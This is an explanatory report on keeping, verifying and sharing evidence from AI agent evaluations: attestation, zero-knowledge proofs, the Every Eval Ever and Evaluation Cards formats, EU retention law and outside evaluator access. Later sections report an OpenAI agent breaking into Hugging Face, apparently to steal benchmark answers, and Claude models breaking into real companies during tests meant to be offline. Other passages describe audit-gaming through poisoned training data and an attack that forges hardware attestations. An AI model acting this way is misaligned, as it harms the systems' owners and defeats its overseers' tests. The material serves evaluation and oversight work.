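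- the agent, or a panel of AI judges, would act the same way again
- a claim marked PROVEN is true
- the agent is certified or complies with any law

The most important gap is that a matching digest doesn't prove the traces came from real runs. The project's handwritten example, from a fictional evaluator, rebuilds with a matching digest and gets a recommendation of PASS. A dishonest vendor could invent 50 traces in the same way. A match also doesn't show whether the evaluator discarded other runs, or who made the record, since signatures are still only planned.

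### Signed capability credentials

An AI agent deciding whether to give work to another may have no time to examine a full record, so *AgentDID* proposes signed credentials. The agent seeking a credential sends an issuer a signed request with claims about itself. The issuer checks who created the agent, looks for a watermark in its text to identify the model, sends test queries to its tools and runs a benchmark. It then issues a signed credential containing the results. Before relying on the credential, the agent with work to give checks the signature and expiry date, whether it trusts the issuer, and whether the credential belongs to the agent presenting it.

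The sample credential is for AgentBench, version 0.2.1. It gives four dimension scores, 0.82 for planning, 0.75 for tool use, 0.68 for working with an operating system and 0.89 for lateral thinking, along with an overall score of 0.785, which is their plain average. Compared with the fields a full record needs, it is thin:

| Part of a full record | In the sample credential |
|---|---|
| Agent configuration | An identifier for the agent; other credentials cover the model and tools |
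| Requirements | None |
| Results | Four dimension scores and their average |
| Uncertainty | No bounds, number of tasks or number of runs |
| Evidence | A link to a report, with no digest of the report |
| Provenance | The benchmark's version and a digest of the dataset; the issuer adds a signature |

Without the number of tasks, nobody can calculate the missing bounds. The report also has no digest, so whoever runs the website could replace it after the issuer has signed the credential. The dataset digest in the sample begins with "e3b0c44", as does the SHA-256 digest of an empty file. It is presumably a placeholder, but it shows that a digest can look convincing without identifying anything.

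The security argument for these credentials assumes that issuers do their job correctly. A careless issuer can also produce a valid signature, so the agent relying on it needs another reason to trust the issuer's tests. *AgentDID* adds a short live check that requires the agent to summarise a text, look up the date and calculate a digest before a deadline. This shows that the agent is running and can use the tools in question, but not that it would still score 0.75.

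### Attested hardware

Some chips can produce evidence that a test took place. A trusted execution environment is a protected area in which a program runs isolated from the rest of the machine, even from the machine's owner. The hardware can sign an attestation, a statement containing digests of the program and of its inputs and output. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to let a developer and an auditor work together without trusting each other:

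1. A publicly known program starts in the protected area, and both sides use an attestation to confirm that it is the right one.
2. The developer sends the model in encrypted form, and the auditor sends the test code and questions the same way.
3. The program runs the test and produces one overall result.
4. The hardware signs a statement that links the result to digests of the model, the code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.

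This would suit a vendor that doesn't want to reveal its migration agent and a company that doesn't want to reveal its customers' data. But for a record with several dimensions, the program would have to output a result for each dimension and digests of the traces, not only an overall result.

The first prototype was expensive. Running a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on ordinary processors cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The same kind of processor cost $2.61 without the protected area, and a graphics chip (GPU) cost $0.12. The protection therefore roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining difference came from not using a GPU. The researchers also had to compress the model, so the attested results don't apply to the uncompressed model that customers use. The compressed version scored 51.4 percent on MMLU, compared with 58.9 percent for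 the uncompressed one.

Newer hardware has removed much of this overhead. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) combined an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100, a GPU with its own protected mode, and measured less than 11 percent overhead for common operations.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies attestation to an agent's guardrail, a program that checks the agent's inputs and outputs. The protected version took 25 to 38 percent longer and needed a server that cost 18.5 times as much per hour, though still only $0.19. In simulated attacks, verification detected every change to the guardrail's code, the attestation or the agent's reply.

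The agent used GPT-5.1 through OpenAI's API, so the model ran outside the protected hardware. The attestation covers the code that calls the model, but it can't establish which model version produced the responses. Similarly, the migration company could attest to its scaffold, tools and grading script, but only the model's provider could attest to the model.

Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. SecurityWeek describes an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory. They extracted cryptographic keys from Intel's and AMD's protected areas, as well as keys that sign attestations. An attacker with an attestation key can bypass the protected mode of NVIDIA's GPUs and run an AI system unprotected while still presenting a valid attestation. The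 attack requires physical access to the machine, and Chantasantitam and colleagues explicitly exclude physical attacks from their guarantees. An attestation from a vendor's own server room is therefore weaker evidence than one from a data centre that the vendor can't enter.

### Cryptographic proofs of an evaluation

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private data that went into it and without relying on special hardware. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this to testing a language model. The auditor first decides what to measure. The developer then publishes a commitment to the model, a code that reveals nothing about the model but prevents the developer from swapping that model for another. The auditor chooses the test texts only after the commitment is published. The developer then runs the model on them and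 supplies the score with a proof that the committed model achieved it.

For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a 512-token text, generating the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds on one A100 GPU, and checking it takes less than half a second. The commitment takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but the developer can reuse it for later audits. With 13 billion parameters, the proof takes 131 seconds. These times are sums of separate measurements on artificial data and include only the main operations, so a complete proof for a real model could take longer.

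That is fast for this kind of proof, but the leading models are much larger, and the trace of a single migration test could easily be a hundred times longer than 512 tokens. The proof also covers only a model's calculations on a given text, not what happened in a database when the agent called a tool. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of methods for AI governance, rates zero-knowledge proofs for the leading models as still requiring research and development. It puts the overhead at orders of magnitude above what is commercially viable, and none of the four vendors it examined offers such proofs.

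The order of the steps in an audit matters as much as the cryptography, because a dishonest developer who knows the test data in advance can train a model to pass. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) took the role of such a developer and constructed training data that led a model to score over 99 percent on the audit's test set but less than 30 percent on fresh examples of the same kind. The proofs were valid, and the developer deployed exactly the model that had passed. Of nine published certification schemes they examined, three were vulnerable to such attacks, and another three would be if the auditor used public test data.

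The defence is to make the developer commit to a model before anyone reveals the test data, as Liang and colleagues do, and to use fresh data for every audit. The migration company can apply the same principle without zero-knowledge proofs by asking the vendor for a digest of the scaffold, instructions and tools, having a witness store it, and only then giving the agent the 50 corrupted-row tests. The digest doesn't cover a hosted model, but committing to it stops the vendor from rewriting the agent's instructions to suit the tests.

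### A perfect record of a bad test

A record can be authentic and unaltered even if the test it describes was flawed. Suppose an independent laboratory runs the corrupted-row tests on attested hardware in a building the vendor can't enter. An outside witness stores a digest after every test, the laboratory signs the record, and an auditor rebuilds every result from its sources. All these checks can pass even if a technician left the list of damaged rows where the agent could have copied it.

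Every check succeeds, because the agent did flag the damaged rows in 46 of 50 tests and nobody has altered or omitted anything. Yet the result is worthless as evidence about the live database. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* describes such scores as accurate about the run but misleading about the agent. In a real example from Jin and colleagues, they could prove cryptographically that certain guardrails had run, but one of those guardrails caught only 54 percent of unsafe content.

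More cryptography would not help, but the existing protection preserves the evidence of the mistake. The traces record the agent opening the list, and neither the vendor nor the technician can remove those lines unnoticed. An auditor who reads the traces can find the fault and reject the result.

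## Record formats and how completely they are filled in

If the migration company invented its own format for its record, an auditor would have to learn that format first, and nobody could easily compare the record with a vendor's. The EvalEval Coalition, a network of AI evaluation researchers, runs two projects that address this problem. Every Eval Ever is the shared format and collection. Evaluation Cards combines the collection's results with descriptions of the benchmarks and shows readers what is missing. Both projects deal mainly with published scores for models, so they show a lot about what evaluators leave out, but they lack some fields that a company needs to decide whether to trust an agent.

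### The Every Eval Ever format

Each record covers one evaluation run. Batzner and colleagues divide it into five blocks, which the company could fill in like this for the corrupted-row tests:

| Block | What it covers | Entry for the corrupted-row tests |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who produced the result, and whether it comes from a run or a published document | The company, from its own run |
| Model | Version, developer, and hosting platform or local software | The dated model version and its provider |
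| Configuration | Randomness, output limits, tools and sandbox | The settings, database client and rollback tool |
| Results | The score, how to read it, and its uncertainty | 0.92, higher is better, 0.812 to 0.968 |
| Individual tests (optional) | Input, output and score for each test | 50 traces with their grades |

The first four blocks go into a main file, which describes the whole run. The results of individual tests go into a companion file with one line per test, and for agents these lines include the messages and tool calls. The main file lists the companion file's location, digest and number of lines.

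The results block can hold a definition of the metric, because one name can refer to different calculations. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a lower value is better. From the same raw result, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 if the evaluator averages over tokens and 8.79 if they average over words. Someone who saw only the metric's name would think the two numbers came from very different models.

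A field in the source block gives the evaluator's relationship to the model, with "first party" meaning the model's developer. This could mislead an auditor of agents, because a vendor that builds a migration agent on somebody else's model and tests its own product would count as a third party. For an agent, the record needs to state the evaluator's relationship to the whole configuration.

Few evaluators would retype their old results into a new format, so the project provides converters for three common test programs: HELM, the LM Evaluation Harness and Inspect AI. Volunteers have added others for public leaderboards. A validator then checks each record for required fields and correct data types. Conversion can introduce errors. For example, if a test has no numeric score, the LM Evaluation Harness converter enters a score of zero and marks the answer as incorrect, so a crashed grader could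 look like a failure by the model. The company should so keep its original logs as well as the converted record.

Nobody may edit an accepted record. Maintainers can instead mark it as retracted, with a reason, or as disputed, and can link it to a corrected version. Batzner and colleagues give the example of an agent's developers who object that a leaderboard used an outdated version of the test software. The maintainers would keep the leaderboard's record, mark it as disputed and invite the developers to submit a new run, without ruling on which run is correct. These procedures are still a proposal, because no such dispute had arisen when the paper appeared.

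### What contributors leave blank

Every Eval Ever accepts partial records. The required fields include the model's name, the score and the record's creation date, but the test date is optional. An auditor checking whether a test took place before a decision may therefore find only the creation date.

By May 2026, the collection contained more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, drawn from 31 reporting formats. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each format fills in a field and then averaged over the formats, giving each the same weight:

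| Field | Average share filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Web address or repository of the source | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty | 30% |
| Hosting platform | 27% |
| Temperature (randomness setting) | 23% |
| Maximum output length | 23% |
| Model size | 3% |
| Model licence | 3% |

For anyone who needs uncertainty bounds, the most serious gap is in the number of samples, at 30 percent. A reader can sometimes look up the size of a well-known benchmark, but that doesn't help with a company's private tests or a run that used only some of the questions.

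Averages that give every format equal weight also make the collection look more complete than it is. The hosting platform is unknown or missing in 98 percent of all rows, but the average across formats is 73 percent. One source, alphaXiv, supplies 71 percent of the rows, which probably explains much of the difference.

### How Evaluation Cards finds the gaps

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines three kinds of data: run results from Every Eval Ever, details such as a model's release date from public catalogues, and benchmark descriptions from Auto-BenchmarkCards, a tool that uses a language model to compile them from papers and dataset pages. Software then matches different names for the same thing, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and places every score on a path from a family of benchmarks down to a single metric. For instance, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on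 "MATH" is one organisation's reported result on the advanced questions in a subset called MATH-500.

For each score, the site shows whether the basic settings are available, how well documented the benchmark is, who reported the score, and whether other reports agree with it. Readers can choose between a technical view that lists the missing fields and a summary in plain language. Reuel and colleagues applied these checks to 101,955 results in June 2026:

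| Finding | Unit | Number of units | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one basic reproducibility field is missing | Combination of model, benchmark and metric | 50,461 | 96.5% |
| The evaluation plan and limits are missing | Combination of model, agent benchmark and metric | Not stated | 100% |
| Documentation fields filled in | Benchmark | 635 | Median 10.7% |
| Only one party reported a result | Pair of model and benchmark | 49,865 | 98.2% |
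| Scores differ by more than 5% of the scale | Group of scores on one metric from several organisations | 181 | 51.9% |

All five figures describe public reports. A laboratory may have complete private files on a test for which it published only a score, and results that never reached the collection are not counted. The figures show what information is available to outsiders, such as a company that relies on published scores to choose a model for its agent.

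### Reading the figures

The 96.5 percent is striking because the test was so easy to pass. For ordinary benchmarks, a record needed only the temperature and the maximum output length, not a random seed or hardware details. Records of agent benchmarks also needed the test software, the evaluation plan and limits on things such as the number of steps. The 100 percent means that nobody could find these in the collection. Agent evaluators may still use plans and limits, since many results come from leaderboards that publish little besides scores.

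Developers' own reports were the least complete. For 180 model-benchmark pairs reported by both the developer and someone else, the developers' entries contained none of the basic fields, while the other entries contained an average of 16.6 percent of them.

The project has since changed the test. The EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* lists eight items, including the reasoning budget, the version of the test software and the number of attempts, and some of them apply only to certain kinds of run. An item now counts as disclosed if any one of several related fields has an entry. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, 78 percent of 134,652 combinations omit at least one item. Both the test and the collection have changed, so the fall from 96.5 percent isn't evidence that reporting has improved. If nothing in a record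 indicates whether the run involved an agent, the software skips the agent-only items, so a record with less information may get fewer checks.

The median of 10.7 percent, or 3 of the 28 documentation fields, needs the most caution because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card from Auto-BenchmarkCards. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a card averaged 93 percent and those without one averaged 11 percent. The median therefore mostly reflects the two thirds of benchmarks that had no card yet, some of which may have thorough documentation elsewhere. A high percentage doesn't prove that an evaluation was rigorous, and Reuel and colleagues warn that developers could present complete documentation as if it did.

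Disagreement between organisations is hard to measure because they rarely report the same thing. The 1.8 percent of pairs with several reporters amounts to about 900, and only 7.2 percent of these had a gap above the threshold. The much higher figure of 51.9 percent (94 of 181) covers only groups in which several organisations had scored the same metric. These groups are a tiny and probably unrepresentative part of the collection, so the figure does not show that half of all published scores are unreliable.

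Some of the gaps may also be due to chance. The threshold for flagging a gap is 5 percent of the metric's scale, regardless of the number of tests. If two laboratories used identical procedures and each ran 50 new corrupted-row tests on an agent with a true success rate of 0.92, their scores would differ by more than five points about 35 percent of the time. On a benchmark with thousands of questions, a gap of three points could be real and still not be flagged.

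Other gaps may come from the software matching the wrong names. In samples of 200, it identified 98.3 percent of models correctly, but only 86.7 percent of metrics and 77.4 percent of benchmarks. In one reported disagreement, Hugging Face gave Llama 3.2 a score of 20.9 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while Arcadia Impact gave it 61.8 percent. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

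### Strict or permissive records

Some researchers want a fixed set of items in every report. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) proposes that agent evaluations report at least the exact versions of the environment and tasks, full traces, a classification of failures, confidence intervals and the conditions tested. It argues that without a standard, results aren't comparable and developers can game the leaderboards. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) has a similar list of six items, one of which separates what an agent attempted, what it technically completed, what it did within the rules and what somebody outside verified. That distinction would be useful to the migration company, because an agent could move the whole database correctly and still break a rule by changing another table on the way.

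The case for requiring fields is that people leave optional ones blank, as the fill rates show, and the missing information may be impossible to recover later. Someone who has just run a test can write down the output limit in a few seconds, and the EvalEval Coalition says most of the disclosures it asks for take little effort. Repeating a test is much more expensive. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the roughly 230,000 evaluations in their collection would cost about $221,000 with a mid-priced model and $368,000 with an expensive one. These estimates assume short questions and exclude the extra cost of running agents.

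But a strict format would have excluded most of the existing evidence. If Evaluation Cards had accepted only combinations with all the basic reproducibility fields, 1,763 of the 50,461 would have remained. A partial record can still be useful to someone who knows what is missing. For instance, if a contributor submitted another MMLU score for LLaMA 65B without naming the test software, Every Eval Ever would accept the score with a warning, and researchers who need that detail could filter the score out.

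The other main argument for permissive records is that evaluators are more likely to adopt them. Reuel and colleagues point out that evaluators have rarely adopted long forms, partly because the forms made them repeat work they had already done for model cards. *Agentic World Modeling* also acknowledges that two of its five items need software that doesn't exist yet. Community Evals, a Hugging Face service that displays scores on a model's page, requires only a dataset, a task and a value for each entry. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a converter that produces these entries from full records and links back to them. People choosing a model see the short entry, and anyone who wants to check it can open the full record.

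Compulsory fields can also lead people to guess, since a hurried tester who can't leave a field blank may enter a default value. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* rules out estimating missing scores and treats gaps as data. But a gap is weak evidence of motive. The Coalition's *Quickstart* goes too far in treating every undisclosed detail as a claim "deliberately not made", because a converter may have copied the score from a leaderboard that had no column for that detail.

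How many fields to require depends on who is writing the record. A public collection of other people's results has to accept whatever information is available. The migration company is documenting its own tests before a risky decision, so it can require every field, as EIO-Agents does with its fixed blocks. It can accept "unknown" for values it can't obtain, but not for the requirement, the decision rule or the number of tests, because the match result depends on them.

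### One format or several

A common format lets people write a converter or a checking program once and use it for every record. It also made the cross-party comparisons possible. For example, when HELM reports GPT-4o's scores on a suite of five benchmarks, Evaluation Cards separates the scores and lists the one for MMLU-Pro beside those from other organisations.

However, different tasks need different information. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls for extra details about long-running agents, such as interruptions, renewed credentials and deleted memory, which would be irrelevant to a multiple-choice test. Groups of agents need a comparison with a single strong agent that has the same total budget. Specialised formats already exist, such as STREAM for chemical and biological evaluations. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that their format works best for text-based tests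 of single models and only partly covers multi-agent systems.

The two approaches are compatible if every record has the same core fields and each kind of task adds its own. Every Eval Ever allows additions in a section for further details, but only as plain text, so the validator can't check whether a required success rate is missing or impossible. New versions of the format can add proper fields, but the designers generally included a field only if it already appeared in at least one existing framework or published result. That rule keeps the format practical but favours what evaluators already report. Benchmark results rarely come with a requirement for a particular job, which may be why the format has no field for one.

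### The field list for the migration agent

The table below lists the fields of a full record. Where a field differs between dimensions, the table uses the corrupted-row tests as the example. "Optional" means that the format has the field but contributors may leave it blank.

| Field | Entry | Every Eval Ever | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run number and date of the record | One number for the run, and the day the company created the record | Yes | Yes |
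| Date of the tests | The day the company ran them | Optional | Optional |
| Model version and platform | The dated version and the provider | Yes, platform optional | Yes, platform optional |
| Scaffold, instructions and tools | Versions, full text and digests | Partly | Partly |
| Memory and displayed identity | A copy of the memory at the start, and the label others saw | No | No |
| Requirement | 0.90, with its owner, version and date | No | Only a link to an advance plan |
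| Description of the tests | How the testers made the 50 cases, and how they differ from live data | Name, source and size | Yes |
| Result | 46 of 50, or 0.92 | Yes | Yes |
| Uncertainty bounds | 0.812 to 0.968 at 95 percent confidence | Optional | Optional |
| Decision rule | Met only if the lower bound reaches the requirement | No | No |
| Match result | Undetermined | No | No |
| Untested dimension | Staying within write permissions, required rate 0.95 | No | No |
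| Evidence | 50 traces and grades, with the file's digest | Optional | Optional link |
| Evaluator | The company, and its relationship to the agent | Relationship to the model only | Relationship to the model only |
| Signature or outside witness | The company's signature and the witness's stored digest | No | No |
| Corrections | A link to any newer record | Yes | Yes |

Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to an advance plan, which could point to a requirement, but the field was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Every Eval Ever requires a score for every result, so write permissions can't have their own entry.

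Despite these gaps, the company can still store the run in Every Eval Ever's common format, with one result for each of the three tested dimensions. It can put the four requirements, the decision rule and the four match results in a second file. That file should cite the run number and a digest of the first file, so that an auditor can tell which results the company compared with its requirements.

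## Retention, access and legal duties

If an auditor arrives long after the tests, the company may have deleted the traces to save space or comply with privacy law, or may refuse to share them. For some AI systems, the law partly governs retention and access, but it treats evidence from tests very differently from logs of an agent in use.

### Test records and logs of use in EU law

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to draw up technical documentation before the systems go on the market. Many of these systems are used in sensitive fields such as hiring, credit and education. Under Annex IV, the documentation must include the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics, and test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation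 available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market.

The EU AI Act covers logs of use in separate articles. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer (the organisation using the system).

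| Material | Who keeps it | Minimum period | Provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test logs and signed test reports | The provider | Ten years from the system's arrival on the market | Annex IV, Articles 11 and 18 |
| Automatic logs of use | The provider, for logs under its control | Six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it | Articles 12 and 19 |
| Automatic logs of use | The deployer, for logs under its control | The same | Articles 12 and 26 |

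Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month retention period for logs. Evidence from tests has to be kept for ten years, so a company that files everything under "agent logs" with a single six-month deletion date could delete that evidence nine and a half years too early.

Article 18 of the EU AI Act gives authorities access to a provider's technical documentation, but it doesn't entitle customers to the test logs. Customers receive instructions for use, which must state the system's level of accuracy. Annex IV doesn't mention uncertainty bounds or a decision rule, so a provider could comply with it without recording what an auditor needs to recompute a match result.

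Moving a customer database is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the migration company can decide what to keep. Two of Bousetouane's reference cases, the agents that assess credit applications and grade exams, would probably be high-risk. But for those agents, Article 18 requires the provider to keep test reports. A bank that bought the credit agent and ran its own tests would have no duty under that article to keep the results, although they might be the best evidence of how the agent handles the bank's customers.

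### The new dates and the draft standards

The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an EU Council announcement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). A provider that starts selling a stand-alone credit agent in January 2028 would have to keep its test reports until January 2038.

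Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly meant to give companies access to the necessary standards before the rules apply. The Act requires a system to be able to log relevant events but leaves most of the technical detail open. Two draft standards address this. ISO/IEC 24970, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers logging by AI systems. prEN 18229-1, from their European counterparts, covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

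If a company follows a harmonised European standard, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers, but only once the EU has published a reference to that standard in its Official Journal. Following a draft does not create this presumption. Both drafts are also about logging, so even their final versions would not specify how the migration company should store a required success rate or an untested dimension.

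### Duties for developers of the largest models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind most agents. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that sets out one way to comply. Developers who follow its transparency chapter keep earlier versions of their model documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. Those who follow the safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, also keep a detailed description of their evaluations and the results for at least ten years.

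The same chapter requires developers to give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This lets the office check individual results as well as the score, but five samples can easily miss a problem. Suppose again that the migration agent had used the testers' list in 6 of the 50 corrupted-row tests. An auditor who read five random traces would have a 49 percent chance of seeing at least one of the six, and would need to read 19 to raise that chance to 95 percent. The office can ask for more samples, and the migration company's auditor should be able to as well.

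California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes a narrower approach. It requires developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks and reports, but lets them redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security. Developers that do so must describe and justify the redactions, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This retention duty applies to information redacted from published documents, not to evaluation traces in general.

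The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to keep enough detail about their tests and results for an outsider to repeat the testing procedure. They had to keep it for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. Later amendments rewrote the act along the lines of California's law, and the amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not appear to include this duty. That would be a pity for auditors, because the duty came closest to requiring a usable evaluation record.

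### What Hugging Face could not recover

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent that the company had been testing on a benchmark broke into Hugging Face, and incomplete logs limited the later reconstruction of what it did. Hugging Face published a technical timeline, which the programmer Willison (2026) described as extremely detailed. But according to a passage in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the timeline covers only the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face was "able to recover" from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. That figure is therefore a minimum, and the number of missing actions can't be determined from it.

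Hugging Face's first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), had sounded more complete. Published on 16 July, it referred to the "full" log of the attacker's actions, with more than 17,000 events. An auditor who read only that account would have thought nothing was missing.

Missing logs weaken conclusions that something did not happen much more than conclusions that it did. A single surviving entry can prove that an agent opened a file, but an incomplete log can't prove that it opened no others. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that some data may have left even if the logs reviewed after the incident show no bulk copying. Similarly, if the migration company had only half the agent's log, an auditor checking write permissions might find a forbidden change but could not establish that there were none.

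Anthropic was able to find past incidents because it had kept its transcripts. In July 2026 it searched about 141,000 of them for cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test that was supposed to be offline. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting material for METR, and the missing set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that software flagged and found no further cases as serious.

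The January transcripts were more than six months old when Anthropic found the incident in them. If the company had applied the AI Act's six-month minimum retention period for usage logs to its test transcripts, it could have deleted the evidence before anyone knew to look for it.

It makes sense for the migration company to count the retention period from the last decision that relied on the record. If the company tested the agent in January and used it for another migration in December, a one-year period counted from the tests would end a month after that migration.

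### Reasons to withhold a record

Keeping everything has costs, and a company can have good reasons not to show an auditor everything it keeps.

The traces may contain personal data, such as customers' names and addresses, if the migration company tested its agent on a realistic copy of the old database. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to keep such data no longer than they need it, and customers can sometimes demand its deletion.

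A vendor may also want to protect its trade secrets, such as the agent's instructions and custom scaffold. Rivals could copy a good rollback procedure from a few complete traces.

Publishing a trace can also leak its test items, leaving them of little use for later tests. Hugging Face believes that the agent in the July incident expected to find the benchmark's reference solutions on the company's systems and wanted to steal them instead of solving the tasks. Companies should therefore store test answers separately from traces, with tighter access.

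Some traces are hazardous in themselves. A full trace from AISI's Zero Energy range would show an attacker how a model got through a hardened network. Such material is also awkward to analyse. When Hugging Face tried to examine the attack logs with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, so it ran an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company. An auditor who pasted a migration trace into a hosted model might send a customer's address or a working password to its provider.

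### Four ways to keep and share evidence

The company can choose among four arrangements for the traces behind its 46 passes and 4 failures, or combine them.

| Arrangement | What an auditor can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full storage, with copies for the auditor | Every action, including whether the agent opened the list of damaged rows | A leak exposes customers' data and the vendor's secrets |
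| Digests only | Whether a file that somebody produces matches the original | No evidence remains if nobody has the file |
| Redacted copies | Whatever the company leaves visible | The company decides what to hide |
| Supervised access | Everything the company agrees to show on its premises | Everybody else has to trust the auditor's account |

Digests take up almost no space and seem harmless to keep, but they can't replace the traces. Suppose the company deletes the 50 traces after a year and keeps their digests. If a former tester finds a backup of a trace, the auditor can compute its digest and check that it matches the stored one. Without a backup, the auditor can't learn anything about the test from the digests. A SHA-256 digest contains 256 bits and a one-megabyte trace contains eight million, so nobody can reconstruct the trace from its digest.

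A digest of a short entry doesn't keep the entry private. There are only ten billion ten-digit telephone numbers, so an ordinary graphics card could compute all their digests within a minute and find the one that matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value to each entry before computing the digest, and keeping that value secret.

Redaction preserves more of the record than deletion, but it changes the file, so the redacted copy no longer matches the original's digest. If the company also stores a digest of each original line of the trace, the auditor can still verify the lines that remain visible. If the company blacks out every customer's name, the auditor can't tell whether the agent missed a duplicate customer. Replacing each name with the same code wherever it appears keeps the duplicates visible.

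A description can sometimes replace a sensitive passage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic removed an entire incident from its public account. Anthropic's own model, Claude, had judged the incident among the most informative about the alignment of Anthropic's models, and argued that the company could have published it in abstract form. Claude is not an independent critic, but Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A migration vendor could similarly write "the agent opened a file containing expected answers" without revealing the file's name or contents.

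Supervised access lets the auditor see the original records without taking copies, which limits the number of places from which they could be stolen. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) reports that attackers stole one of METR's access keys in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near misses. Supervised access, however, depends on the company keeping the originals and continuing to cooperate.

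The migration company could reasonably keep encrypted originals on its own systems, use redacted copies for routine work, lodge digests with an outside witness, and give auditors supervised access to the originals when they need it.

### Anthropic's tiers of access

Developers of leading models are trying supervised access on a larger scale. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish reasoned conclusions.

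The company is setting up three tiers, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes in a Reuters report:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second tier |

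Evaluators in the second and third tiers can publicly challenge a redaction. Six METR employees have third-tier access, with company hardware and office space, but they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, which some experts see as a threat to the evaluators' independence.

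### What METR saw and the public did not

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what a reader can miss without the underlying material. In a review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this partly on evidence from outside the report and considered the report inadequate on its own.

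METR had the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, was based on that document alone. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and made no redactions. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Public readers could learn this conclusion but could not examine the examples.

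A second review covered the section on AI that speeds up AI research. The public report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

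Both versions can be true. But if the migration company's decision rule required two, the public wording would read as "not met" and the private wording as "undetermined". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

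METR published its own estimate on the same day in November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after eleven weeks of work with internal data and about fifteen staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

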